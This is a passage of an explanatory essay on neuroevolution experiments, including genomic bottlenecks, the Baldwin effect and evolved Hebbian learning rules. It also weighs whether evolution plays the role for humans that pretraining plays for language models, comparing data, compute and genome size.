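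A newer study, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applies a g-network to a memory task. Its p-network receives a stream of zeros and ones and must output whether the last two digits contain an odd or even number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to 40. The p-network starts with one module of 20 to 80 neurons. Each time it learns a length, it gains a copy of that module with the internal wiring fixed. The g-network generates only the links from one module to the next.

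With 80 neurons per module, each set of links has 6,400 weights, so a directly trained network needs more adjustable values as it grows, while the g-network stays nearly the same size. The g-network's links are much more alike from one module to the next, and in networks with small modules they withstand random damage better. The researchers report greater "learning efficiency", which they define as the length of sequence mastered divided by the number of adjustable values. This measures how compactly the network is described and doesn't show that it needs fewer examples. Some g-networks took longer than directly trained networks to begin learning.

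### Selecting for quick learning

Barabási and Beynon tested what happens when the genome has to support learning as well as inborn skill. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each trial, a network saw one example of each of five characters, took two small learning steps, and then had to recognise new examples of the same characters. The researchers adjusted the genome according to how well the network did after learning, and set aside more than 400 characters for the final test.

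A genome with 10-fold compression reached 90.5 per cent, slightly better than the 89.5 per cent of a network whose starting weights were trained directly for the same purpose. The score was 89.3 per cent with 25-fold compression and still 83.2 per cent with 1,000-fold compression, using the spatial version. The uncompressed network reached its best score sooner but then got worse as it began to memorise the training characters, while the compressed ones did not.

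So the same kind of wiring rules can prepare a network either to perform at once or to learn quickly, depending on what the outer loop rewards. The size of the genome did not determine which. This experiment still used ordinary training as its learning rule, although the researchers also tuned the learning step size for each group of weights, which is a small part of such a rule.

Compressing the learning rules themselves has proved harder. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, started from networks in which every synapse has its own version of Hebb's rule. They reasoned that a smaller set of shared rules would cope better with changed environments. But their method had to find the rules and assign them to synapses at the same time, and the networks performed poorly. Joachim Pedersen and Sebastian Risi had more success in *Evolving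 and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules: Increasing Generalization by Decreasing the Number of Rules* (2021). They evolved many rules, merged similar ones, and then evolved the merged set again. The poor performance in the 2020 study may therefore have come from the search method, not from any difficulty in storing learning rules in a small genome.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) combines inherited wiring with learning during life. A compact genome grows the network, and a single learning rule then changes all its synapses. The grown networks had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, and the wiring affected performance more than learning did. The comparison is uncertain because only 65 of the random networks were competent and their connection strengths followed a different pattern. The learning rule was also deliberately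 simple, so a more complex one might have contributed more.

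## Experiments that evolve a readiness to learn

The g-networks passed on skills because the researchers selected for low error before training. An outer loop that evolves a readiness to learn has to score each network after it has learned, but pass on only what the network started with. Researchers have used this method to evolve networks that are useless before training and learn quickly. But their inherited information is often as large as a full list of weights and tends to suit a single task.

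### A needle in a haystack

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) gave the first computer demonstration of the Baldwin effect. Their imaginary organism has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arrangements is useful. Selection cannot approach it step by step, because an organism with 19 correct connections leaves no more offspring than one with none.

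Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it incorrectly, and one leaves it as an open switch for learning to set. The organism learns by setting all its open switches at random on every trial, and it stops if it finds the correct arrangement.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the setup, in which each generation has 1,000 organisms and each organism gets 1,000 trials. At the start, half of all genes are open, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong. The sooner an organism succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent.

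Without open switches, a first generation of 1,000 random organisms would contain 0.001 good ones on average. With them, an organism can succeed if it has no wrong genes, and the chance of that is:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

About three organisms in the first generation could succeed. A typical one has 13 open switches, which take 8,192 trials on average to set correctly, so it has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding in its lifetime. Averaged over all possible numbers of open switches, 0.56 organisms in the first generation succeed, nearly 600 times as many as without learning. Giving an organism a thousand trials therefore helps the search about as much as adding almost 600 organisms, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's claim that a learning trial can help almost as much as a whole new organism.

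The table shows the chances of an organism whose other genes are all correct.

| Open switches | Trials needed on average | Chance of success within 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 0 | None | Correct from birth |

Each extra correct gene halves the search, so organisms that start closer to the answer leave more offspring. According to Houghton, the wrong genes have disappeared by about the 20th generation. That takes about 20,000 organisms, while a blind search would need about a million. Organisms don't pass on the settings they found; selection only favours those with fewer settings left to find.

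At that point about 55 per cent of genes are correct and 45 per cent are still open, and the proportions then stay the same. The average organism inherits 11 connections and learns the other nine. Hinton and Nowlan explain that a few trials are nearly always enough to learn the last few connections, so there is little pressure to fix them in the genes. But learning nine connections takes 512 trials on average, or half a lifetime, so this cannot be the full explanation. Chance may also have removed the correct gene for some connections early on, when very few organisms succeeded.

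Selection on learning therefore encoded some knowledge in the genome and left the rest to be learned. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation showed only that selection easily favours an ability to learn. They also estimate how likely a learned behaviour is to become fully inborn, and find that with some settings learning raises this chance by several orders of magnitude.

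The organism must also recognise the good arrangement when it finds it, so evolution must first supply the ability to do so. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits now specified by genes may once have been goals of an ancestor's behaviour. Inborn reward signals have a similar role in Byrnes's theory.

### How far the Baldwin effect reaches

Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they accept that the effect matters little if evolution can already improve a trait in small steps. Learning can also slow evolution down. The table shows one way this can happen, since organisms with five open switches do almost as well as those with none, so selection between them is weak. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of chess-playing networks, cites earlier work by Peter Turney in which whether learning speeds up or slows down evolution depends on how stable the environment is.

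*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* also objects that the organisms search at random and do not really learn. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a better learning method should strengthen the effect. It is harder to know how far the result applies to real genomes. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most later simulations also used simple strings of genes, in environments that changed slowly or not at all.

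The 1987 paper also explains why direct inheritance of learned traits would be difficult even if biology allowed it. An animal would have to work backwards from a learned habit, through learning and development, to the genetic change that would produce it. Shuvaev and colleagues solved this problem by training the g-network to reproduce the learned weights.

### Starting weights that train quickly

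Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, applied selection on learning to ordinary networks. In each generation they did the following:

1. They copied the best few networks of the previous generation and added a small random change to every weight.
2. They trained each copy briefly by the usual method.
3. They scored the trained copies.
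4. They bred the next generation from the best scorers, using the weights those networks had before training.

Training therefore affected only which networks became parents. The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training alone and mutation and selection without training both reached the full 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept the pole up for 5.28 steps before training, compared with 6.88 for untrained random networks, a difference that could be due to chance.

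The evolved networks still behaved differently from random ones. In 10,000 made-up situations, they pushed the cart with a similar range of forces to the networks that could balance the pole. They also agreed with those networks on whether to push left or right more often than chance. Midler and Vazquez call this latent learning, but they did not test whether it helped the networks learn to balance faster.

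They tested speed on a second task, which was to match items with their properties, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Networks normally learn the broad categories first, such as plants and animals, then narrower ones such as birds and fish. The evolved networks began to separate all levels at once. Their error before training never fell over 4,000 generations, yet the training they needed to pass 99 per cent accuracy dropped steadily:

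1,597 epochs with no evolution → 148 epochs after 4,000 generations

The evolved networks had almost no skill at birth but learned about eleven times as fast, as the third claim predicts. But evolution and the final test used the same items and properties, so the networks may have inherited something specific to this task that becomes useful only after some training, rather than a general ability to learn. One reviewer suggested evolving networks on a range of tasks before testing them on a particular one.

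Random drift may explain part of the speed-up. Each generation added random changes with a typical size of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations without any selection, these would add up to about:

0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

The original weights were all between −0.1 and 0.1, so drift alone could have made them several times larger. Networks of this kind often start learning slowly when their weights are close to zero. Shuvaev and colleagues' digit network also learned faster than usual with its weights shuffled. Shuffling the evolved weights in the same way would show whether they need to be in particular places, but Midler and Vazquez did not report such a test.

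The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026. The editors called the work useful but the evidence incomplete, and said it was unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that alternate brief training and random changes without selection, to show how much selection contributed. The other thought the method was a rediscovery. MAML, a 2017 method, also looks for starting weights that need only a few steps of training, and a 2020 version uses an evolutionary outer loop. Midler and Vazquez had also listed Hinton and Nowlan's simulation among models that pass on learned weights, but it does not pass them on.

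The main limitation for studying the genomic bottleneck is that offspring inherit every weight, with no limit on the size of what they inherit. Barabási and Beynon's character-recognition test is closer to biology in this respect because it uses a compressed genome.

### Inheriting the rule instead of the weights

*Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved networks that keep learning, nearly states the third claim. It says that human genes evolved to provide recipes for learning many general skills, not to teach specific tasks. In a test of whether this could work, each network should start life with random weights and inherit only its learning rules.

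Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, built such a network. At every time step, each connection changes its weight by:

η × (A × sender × receiver + B × sender + C × receiver + D)

"Sender" and "receiver" are the activity of the two neurons that the connection joins. The A term is Hebb's rule. The B and C terms each depend on only one of the neurons, D adds a constant increase or decrease, and η sets the overall speed of change. Evolution chooses all five numbers separately for each connection. The network never receives its score during life, so it can adjust only from its sensory input.

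In a car-racing game, the network had 91,328 connections that learned, and it inherited five numbers for each, or 456,640 in total. It also inherited 1,362 fixed weights for processing the picture. It scored 872, while a network with evolved fixed weights scored 711. A score of about 900 counts as solving the game.

The second task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. The network controlling the robot had 12,288 connections and inherited 61,440 numbers. The table shows how far the robot walked with the best networks.

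| Robot | Evolved learning rules | Evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg, never seen during evolution | 452 | 68 |

The weights started out random and reached useful values within 30 to 80 of the robot's 1,000 time steps. When the researchers set a third of the weights to zero, the robot recovered within a few steps. Learning rules made the robot perform worse with bodies it had evolved to control and better with an unfamiliar one, although results with the unfamiliar body varied considerably between evolutionary runs.

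A network that starts with random weights can still inherit a lot of knowledge through its learning rules. If A, B and C are zero and η × D is 0.02, the weight rises by 1 over 50 steps whatever the robot senses. The genome then determines the weight almost as surely as if it had listed it, but with a delay. The rules have plenty of room for such knowledge because they use five numbers per connection, whereas listing the weights would take only one. Palm and colleagues also worried that rules for individual synapses might encode very specific behaviour instead of a general way of learning.

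They repeated the experiments with more variations of each task, and the rules again worked when starting from random weights. The advantage over fixed weights was less clear. In car racing, fixed weights scored higher in four of five conditions. A robot with unusually long front legs, new to both networks, travelled 364 units with the rules and 202 with fixed weights, but both results varied widely.

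### From 12,288 rules to 384

When Palm and colleagues made many connections share a rule, the robot with its normal body covered at most 3 units, compared with 928 when each connection had its own rule. A different search method raised the shared-rule maximum to 555. The setup limited the number of rules but not the size of the genome, since the version with 96 rules also needed a learned table of almost 1.2 million numbers to assign rules to connections.

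Pedersen and Risi merged similar learning rules, reducing 12,288 rules to 384 and the number of parameters from 61,440 to 1,920. They tested the robot with its original body and with 30 new ones. The smaller set of rules made it more robust, as the bottleneck idea predicts. But networks with fixed weights did about as well when the researchers added noise while evolving them, so learning was not the only way to cope with new bodies.

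Pedersen and Risi also found that starting with 500 rules gave worse results than starting with more and merging them. If evolution works similarly, a compact set of rules could be easy to store but hard to find directly.

The 1,920 numbers also leave out which rule each connection uses. Picking one of 384 rules takes 8.6 bits. If each number takes 8 bits, the sizes are:

| What the genome lists | Size |
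|---|---|
| 12,288 separate rules | 61 kB |
| 384 shared rules | 2 kB |
| Which of the 384 rules each connection uses | 13 kB |
| 12,288 fixed weights, for comparison | 12 kB |

The rules alone fit through a narrow bottleneck, but the rules and the assignments together take up slightly more space than a plain list of weights. A real genome could save most of this space by attaching each rule to a pair of cell types, as wiring rules are.

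Other researchers have not used separate rules at all. *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* describes a method that evolves learning rules as short formulas. The method found both known and previously unknown ways to learn from rewards. *Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (2026) trains one local rule on several network designs, and the rule also works on designs it was not trained on. A short formula might take up less than a kilobyte, so many would fit in the brain's share of the genome, even at the lowest estimate of 1 megabyte.

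### When selection prefers a fixed answer

Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, let evolution choose only the wiring. The weights start at random in each life and change by a fixed version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections more when the reward is higher. On four control tasks, this method gave better and more consistent results than evolving the wiring and weights together without learning. It performed about the same with or without Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit learned weights, which suggests that such inheritance may not always matter. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) cites settings in which evolution does better without it.

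Lin and Chen also prove that, in a simplified model, the total shortfall from the best combination of wiring and weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would therefore cut the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. But the proof assumes that the learning rule already pushes the weights in a helpful direction, so it doesn't show that evolution would find such a rule.

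*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* let evolution adjust the learning rule too. A genome of 54 numbers grew each network, and two more set how fast its connections changed and how fast the changes faded. These two numbers never improved the final result. In one test, a two-part swinging arm suddenly became heavier partway through. Evolution took ten generations to reach a given score with the learning numbers and three without them, and the final score was slightly lower with them.

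Learning could have helped in that test. When the researchers searched for the best two numbers for each network separately, between 87 and 96 per cent of capable networks coped better with the heavier arm. Within 200 generations, however, evolution more easily produced wiring that handled both weights without learning.

The study compares this with a 2022 analysis by Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler, who found a sharp threshold between learning and fixed behaviour. Whether a species evolves to learn depends on how uncertain its environment is, how hard the task is and how long the animal lives. If finding a good strategy would take too much of a lifetime, a fixed rule of thumb does better, even where learning would eventually lead to a better strategy. The threshold does not depend on the size of the genome, so a small genome alone would not push evolution towards learning.

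### What the networks inherit

| Experiment | What offspring inherit | What learning changes during life | Size of the inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | Some connections, plus open switches | The open switches | 32 bits |
| Midler and Vazquez | All starting weights | The inherited weights | As many numbers as weights |
| Najarro and Risi, robot | A learning rule for each connection | Random starting weights | 61,440 numbers |
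| Pedersen and Risi, robot | Shared learning rules | Random starting weights | 1,920 numbers, plus the assignments |
| Lin and Chen | The wiring | Random starting weights | Depends on the wiring |
| *Activity-Dependent Plasticity* | Growth rules and two learning settings | The weights that development produced | 56 numbers |

Pedersen and Risi's result is the best support here for the third claim. Their robot inherits no weights, learns to walk within its lifetime and does better on new bodies when it has fewer rules. A genome could therefore plausibly pass on mainly a way of learning. But evolution selected these rules for walking, and the list of which rule each connection uses could also hold knowledge about how to walk. Midler and Vazquez report a larger gain in learning speed, but their experiment lacks the size limit that the argument depends on.

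A stronger test would limit the whole inheritance, including any assignments, to a fixed number of bits and evolve it on many unrelated tasks. The networks would then have to learn new tasks that share little with the old ones. If the same small genome sped up learning on most of the new tasks, it would be hard to explain the improvement as hidden knowledge of any single task.

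## Whether evolution counts as the human equivalent of pretraining

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026, also published as *The sample efficiency black hole*) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters some 200 million words by adulthood. It estimates that developers train the strongest language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), somewhere between 50,000 and a million times as many.

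One explanation for why language models need more words than children is that a model begins pretraining with random weights, while a child begins with a brain that selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution did for the child what pretraining does for the model, it is unfair to count only the words the child has heard, and the model may not be an especially slow learner.

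The size of the gap is uncertain. Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people and models reach different levels. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even small language models seem to predict the next word better than people do, and that large ones have learned far more facts than any person. So some of those trillions of tokens went toward knowledge that no person has.

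Children also take in much more than words. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 LessWrong post that predates Patel's essay, Samuel Knoche estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 15 times the information in the largest text collections used to train open models. Patel puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at least hundreds of times less than Knoche's figure. Most of what we see is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it to count. People born blind or deaf have ordinary intelligence, which suggests that the raw amount matters little.

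### Five versions of the comparison

Zador suggests that "supervised learning" could as well be called "supervised evolution" because, he argues, far more of the data behind an animal's abilities comes from the life experience of quadrillions of ancestors than from its own. Evolution extracts regularities from that experience as a reinforcement algorithm would, with the number of offspring as the reward. He contrasts this with transfer learning, in which engineers start from most or all of the weights of a network trained on another task. A genome carries much less information than those weights, so he thinks it may favour rules general enough to work in both visual and auditory cortex.

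In Patel's October 2025 interview, Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution". He meant that it is a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence, so that other kinds of training can work from there. He had first supposed that evolution somehow encodes a brain's weights in DNA, but dropped that idea when Patel objected.

He then distinguished two effects of pretraining. A model picks up facts, and it develops internal circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, including circuits for learning from examples in its prompt. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core. Patel suggested that pretraining might resemble evolution in this second respect, because it builds something that can learn.

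In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman extends the comparison with evolution to all training that changes a network's weights, which is usually done by gradient descent. He thinks human learning corresponds to what a trained model does with the text it is given. He concedes that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has information, and that they can do far more at the start of a conversation than a newborn can.

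Byrnes proposed nearly the opposite comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He likens the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, a person's life to the training run, and evolution to the engineers. He argues that learning algorithms are simple enough for people to design and take too much computation to run millions of times in an automated search, so AI developers have no need to repeat what evolution did.

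| | Evolution corresponds to | Learning during life corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | Part of a network's training | The rest of its training |
| Karpathy | Pretraining, loosely | Later training |
| Buckman | All training that changes weights | Learning from the prompt |
| Patel | The search for settings and loss functions | Training the weights |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing the code | Training the weights |

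Saying that evolution explains the gap doesn't settle which row is right. As Knoche notes, we would still need to explain what the genome encodes that lets people learn from so little. That could be a large brain, a good learning rule, inborn rewards or some knowledge about objects. Evolution is part of the explanation in every case, so the dispute is over whether it supplied anything like the contents of a pretrained network.

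### Weights that would not fit

Patel argues that evolution could not have pretrained the brain's weights, because a genome is too small to store them. At his rough figure of 5 trillion parameters, and one byte for each, a frontier model would take up 5 terabytes. That is about 6,700 times the size of the human genome, and some 360,000 times the middle estimate of 14 megabytes for the brain.

The genome is too small to hold a copy of the weights, but it could still hold a strong prior, because a prior can be stored in much less space than a list of weights. The convolution rule, for example, takes perhaps 100 bytes and replaces millions of separate weights. Even 7.5 megabytes could in principle save an ideal learner about 0.3 bits per word, averaged over every word it hears by adulthood. Patel's conclusion also requires that nothing much smaller than the weights could do the same job, which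 the size of the genome cannot establish.

A language model's parameter count may also overstate how much of the model we should compare with the genome. If Karpathy is right about the cognitive core, many of the weights store facts that a learner could do without. A reader of Buckman's essay similarly argued that a model's real core is probably much smaller and sparser than its parameter count suggests. The reader admitted that this core is hard to find, and until someone extracts one, we can't say whether it would fit in a genome.

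A better argument against a close match is that much of what a language model learns in pretraining, such as written English, chess openings and Python, is far too recent for selection to have built into the brain. Whatever evolution supplied must have been more general.

Patel proposes that evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as the speed of learning) and loss functions, and he credits Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. But a loss function can contain knowledge about the world, as in Byrnes's example of the skittering shape.

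### A video game without its clues

If people learn a task quickly because of prior knowledge, hiding the clues that let them use it should slow them down. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple browser game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. Players knew the controls and that they should finish quickly, but not the goal. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or rules, and recruited 120 new people for each version.

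| Version | Average time in minutes | What players could no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | Knowing what each thing is |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | The same, with wrong clues added |
| Textures in the empty space | 4.7 | Seeing which surfaces they could stand on or climb |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | Expecting similar things to behave alike |
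| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | Treating distinct objects as places to explore |
| All object clues hidden | 20 | All of the above, except the false clues |

In the last version players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So people depend heavily on priors, but the experiment can't show where those priors came from. Players surely learned that keys open doors, because keys are too recent for knowledge of them to have evolved.

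Other expectations could be inherited. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Losing the expectations that appear earliest also slowed players most. That fits an inherited starting point, as does the finding that chicks still expected hidden objects to stay put after seeing thousands of impossible events. But two-month-olds have already seen a great deal, so they could have learned even the earliest of these expectations.

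A comparison with a learning program shows how much of the gap was left. On a smaller version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, and a program that rewarded itself for finding surprises needed about 4 million. New textures that hid the usual clues raised the human figure to 6,500 and left the program's roughly the same:

4,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1,300

4,000,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 600

Hiding the clues therefore halved the ratio, but people were still hundreds of times more efficient than the program. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow means left, and that games have goals. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network had its own built-in prior that they would.

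Better learning methods have since closed much of the gap in some games. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. Starting with no experience, it played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score on 15. It did worst in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring any points. In one of these, Private Eye, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000.

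Those are the games where knowing about doors, keys and goals should help most. A commenter on Knoche's post pointed to a 2021 study in which a program started with hand-written concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. This suggests that a good prior can make up for an ordinary learning method, but it doesn't show whether people inherit those concepts or learn them in childhood.

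Priors can also make a learner do worse. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed people a robot and a princess. All the players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found nearly four times as much reward, because it came across rewards hidden along the way.

### What a bigger brain could save

Evolution might have made people efficient learners without giving them knowledge, just by enlarging the brain. This would have required very little information in the genome, and larger networks generally need less data. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, which Knoche compares with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 times as large as the model.

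Patel answers this argument with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, in what researchers call the Chinchilla paper:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the term for size comes to β/α, or 0.82, times the term for data. Now make the model infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without any increase in loss, and the amount of data needed falls by a factor of:

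1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, which is far too little to explain a ratio of 50,000 or more. His answer assumes that the developer split the budget optimally between model size and data, but companies often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. For a model a tenth of the optimal size, trained on ten times the data, the same formula gives about a 200-fold saving, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

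Repeating the data helps a little more. Knoche reports that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on that much new text, and the brain also replays its memories. If this saving multiplied with the one from size, which nobody has shown, they would together account for a factor of 34 to 800. Something else would have to explain the remaining factor of about 60 to 30,000.

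Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what evolution contributed. The formula describes networks that start from random weights and all learn by much the same method, so either a better starting point or a better method would put a learner on a different curve.

Knoche argued that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has first had nearly two decades of other experience. In the comments, Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare those 30 hours with all the data behind a self-driving car. But he said that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he thought, some company would already have used it.

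Knoche replied that the models' small size may be a large part of the problem. The computer in a recent Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is about 17,500 hours if the car never stops, so even if he is right, the model would need hundreds of times more practice than a teenager.

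Byrnes's test gives the algorithm and the teenager equal experience but doesn't equalize what they start with. An algorithm could fail it because its way of learning is worse, or because it lacks structure that evolution built into the teenager. Byrnes favours the first explanation. He accepts that the story of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together", but rejects it because brains never stop learning, plan using a model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model.

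Byrnes also objects to treating replay as a reduction in the experience a system needs. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that even if it needed only 100 real games and could imagine the rest, the 40 million would remain an important fact about how such systems learn. A person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

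Gwern doubts both that evolution supplied rich priors and that the brain has a better learning rule than the standard method for training artificial networks. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but none has clearly beaten that method. Some prey animals run within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. Gwern also considers the search for inborn mental modules a complete failure, which seems too strong given the evidence for inborn reactions and expectations in other animals.

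Gwern's own explanation, offered as speculation, is that a brain is enormous for the amount of data it gets, and learns in a way that discourages memorising and so forces it to find general patterns. If so, evolution would have passed on the brain's size and training schedule. Researchers have hardly begun to train networks of that size in that way.

### Learning one more skill

Patel's second argument doesn't depend on how well evolution prepared us. If pretraining brings a model level with a newborn, or even an educated adult, the model should then learn each new skill about as quickly as a person does. But according to Patel, AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and scoring guides, and a model may attempt every task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. An educated person needs far less teaching to learn another programming language.

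Models can learn some things from very few examples when the examples are in the prompt. Knoche notes that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the documentation once. On Buckman's view, learning from the prompt is the proper counterpart of human learning, and the expensive training by experts corresponds to further evolution.

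While interviewing Karpathy, Patel said that models seem most intelligent when they work something out within a prompt, and he offered a calculation that may help explain why. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model, on 15 trillion tokens. In the version with 70 billion parameters, the weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token, whereas the working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token of the prompt, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

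Learning from a prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model starts its next conversation without what it learned unless someone saves the text and supplies it again. By contrast, a person who learns a programming language this year can build on it next year. Byrnes makes a related point in an essay on the evolution analogy: without constant updating, a person's stored knowledge would be like an amnesiac's.

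Spending on experts is also evidence for Patel. If a good textbook in the prompt were enough to teach a profession, companies would have less reason to spend billions of dollars a year on examples. But they may also pay because training makes a skill more reliable and cheaper to use, and they can spread the cost over many users. His argument is therefore convincing for lasting, complex skills and much weaker for small ones.

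An adult's speed at learning a new programming language is also weaker evidence about evolution than it seems, because the adult has already lived for twenty years or more, gone to school and probably learned another programming language. We would need to know how much of that speed comes from abilities already present at birth.

### Four things to count

People disagree partly because they count different things. Patel's first argument is about the number of bits that evolution passes on, while Zador's is about the data that ancestors encountered. Others have counted the computation. Karpathy and Buckman are more concerned with what the process produces, a learner that can learn a lot from little data. The table compares evolution with the pretraining of Llama 3 on each of these points.

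| What we count | Evolution | Pretraining of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Bits passed on | At most 750 MB, of which perhaps 14 MB concerns the brain | 140 GB |
| Data encountered | The lives of quadrillions of ancestors | 15 trillion tokens |
| Computation | About 10⁴¹ operations | About 6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Effect on later learning | A few hundred million words are enough to master a language | A few examples are enough for many small tasks |

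After pretraining, Llama 3 holds 10,000 times as much information as the brain's share of the genome, based on the middle estimate for the genome. Larger models hold more. Measured by the amount of information passed on, evolution is very different from pretraining and closer to the code in Byrnes's comparison.

Evolution is far larger than a language model's pretraining when measured by the data encountered. If only one quadrillion ancestors had each lived for an hour and taken in one token's worth of experience per second, they would have encountered 3.6 × 10¹⁸ tokens, or 240,000 times Llama 3's training data. By this measure, people look much less data-efficient than language models.

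But evolution used that experience very inefficiently. In pretraining, every token provides a separate correction to the weights, whereas selection acts only through the number of offspring. By the earlier rough estimate, selection has gained one bit for every 240 lives since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. At 20 years per life, that is one bit per 100 billion waking seconds, while Llama 3 has one bit of storage for every 14 training tokens. The amount our ancestors experienced is therefore a poor measure of how much pretraining we have had.

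**Computation.** The best-known attempt to count this is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra wanted to predict when developers could afford to train AI with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She used several guesses about how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and weighted them by how plausible she found each. A summary by the research group Epoch AI gives these figures:

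| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain running from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, three versions | A network that runs on as much computation as a brain, with parameters to match | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All animals with neurons, throughout their history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

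She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all of these were too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, which performs about 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt revisited the estimate in 2023 and got an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰, which is not very different on this scale. Neither figure includes the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in. But most of the operations controlled the bodies of worms with no human descendants, so a more direct search might need far fewer.

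A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second carries out about 10²⁴ over 32 years, far fewer than evolution did. Cotra raised her estimate well above this, partly because man-made machines tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Llama 3's pretraining took about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in total. That is more than a human brain performs while growing up, but only about one part in 16 quadrillion of what evolution used.

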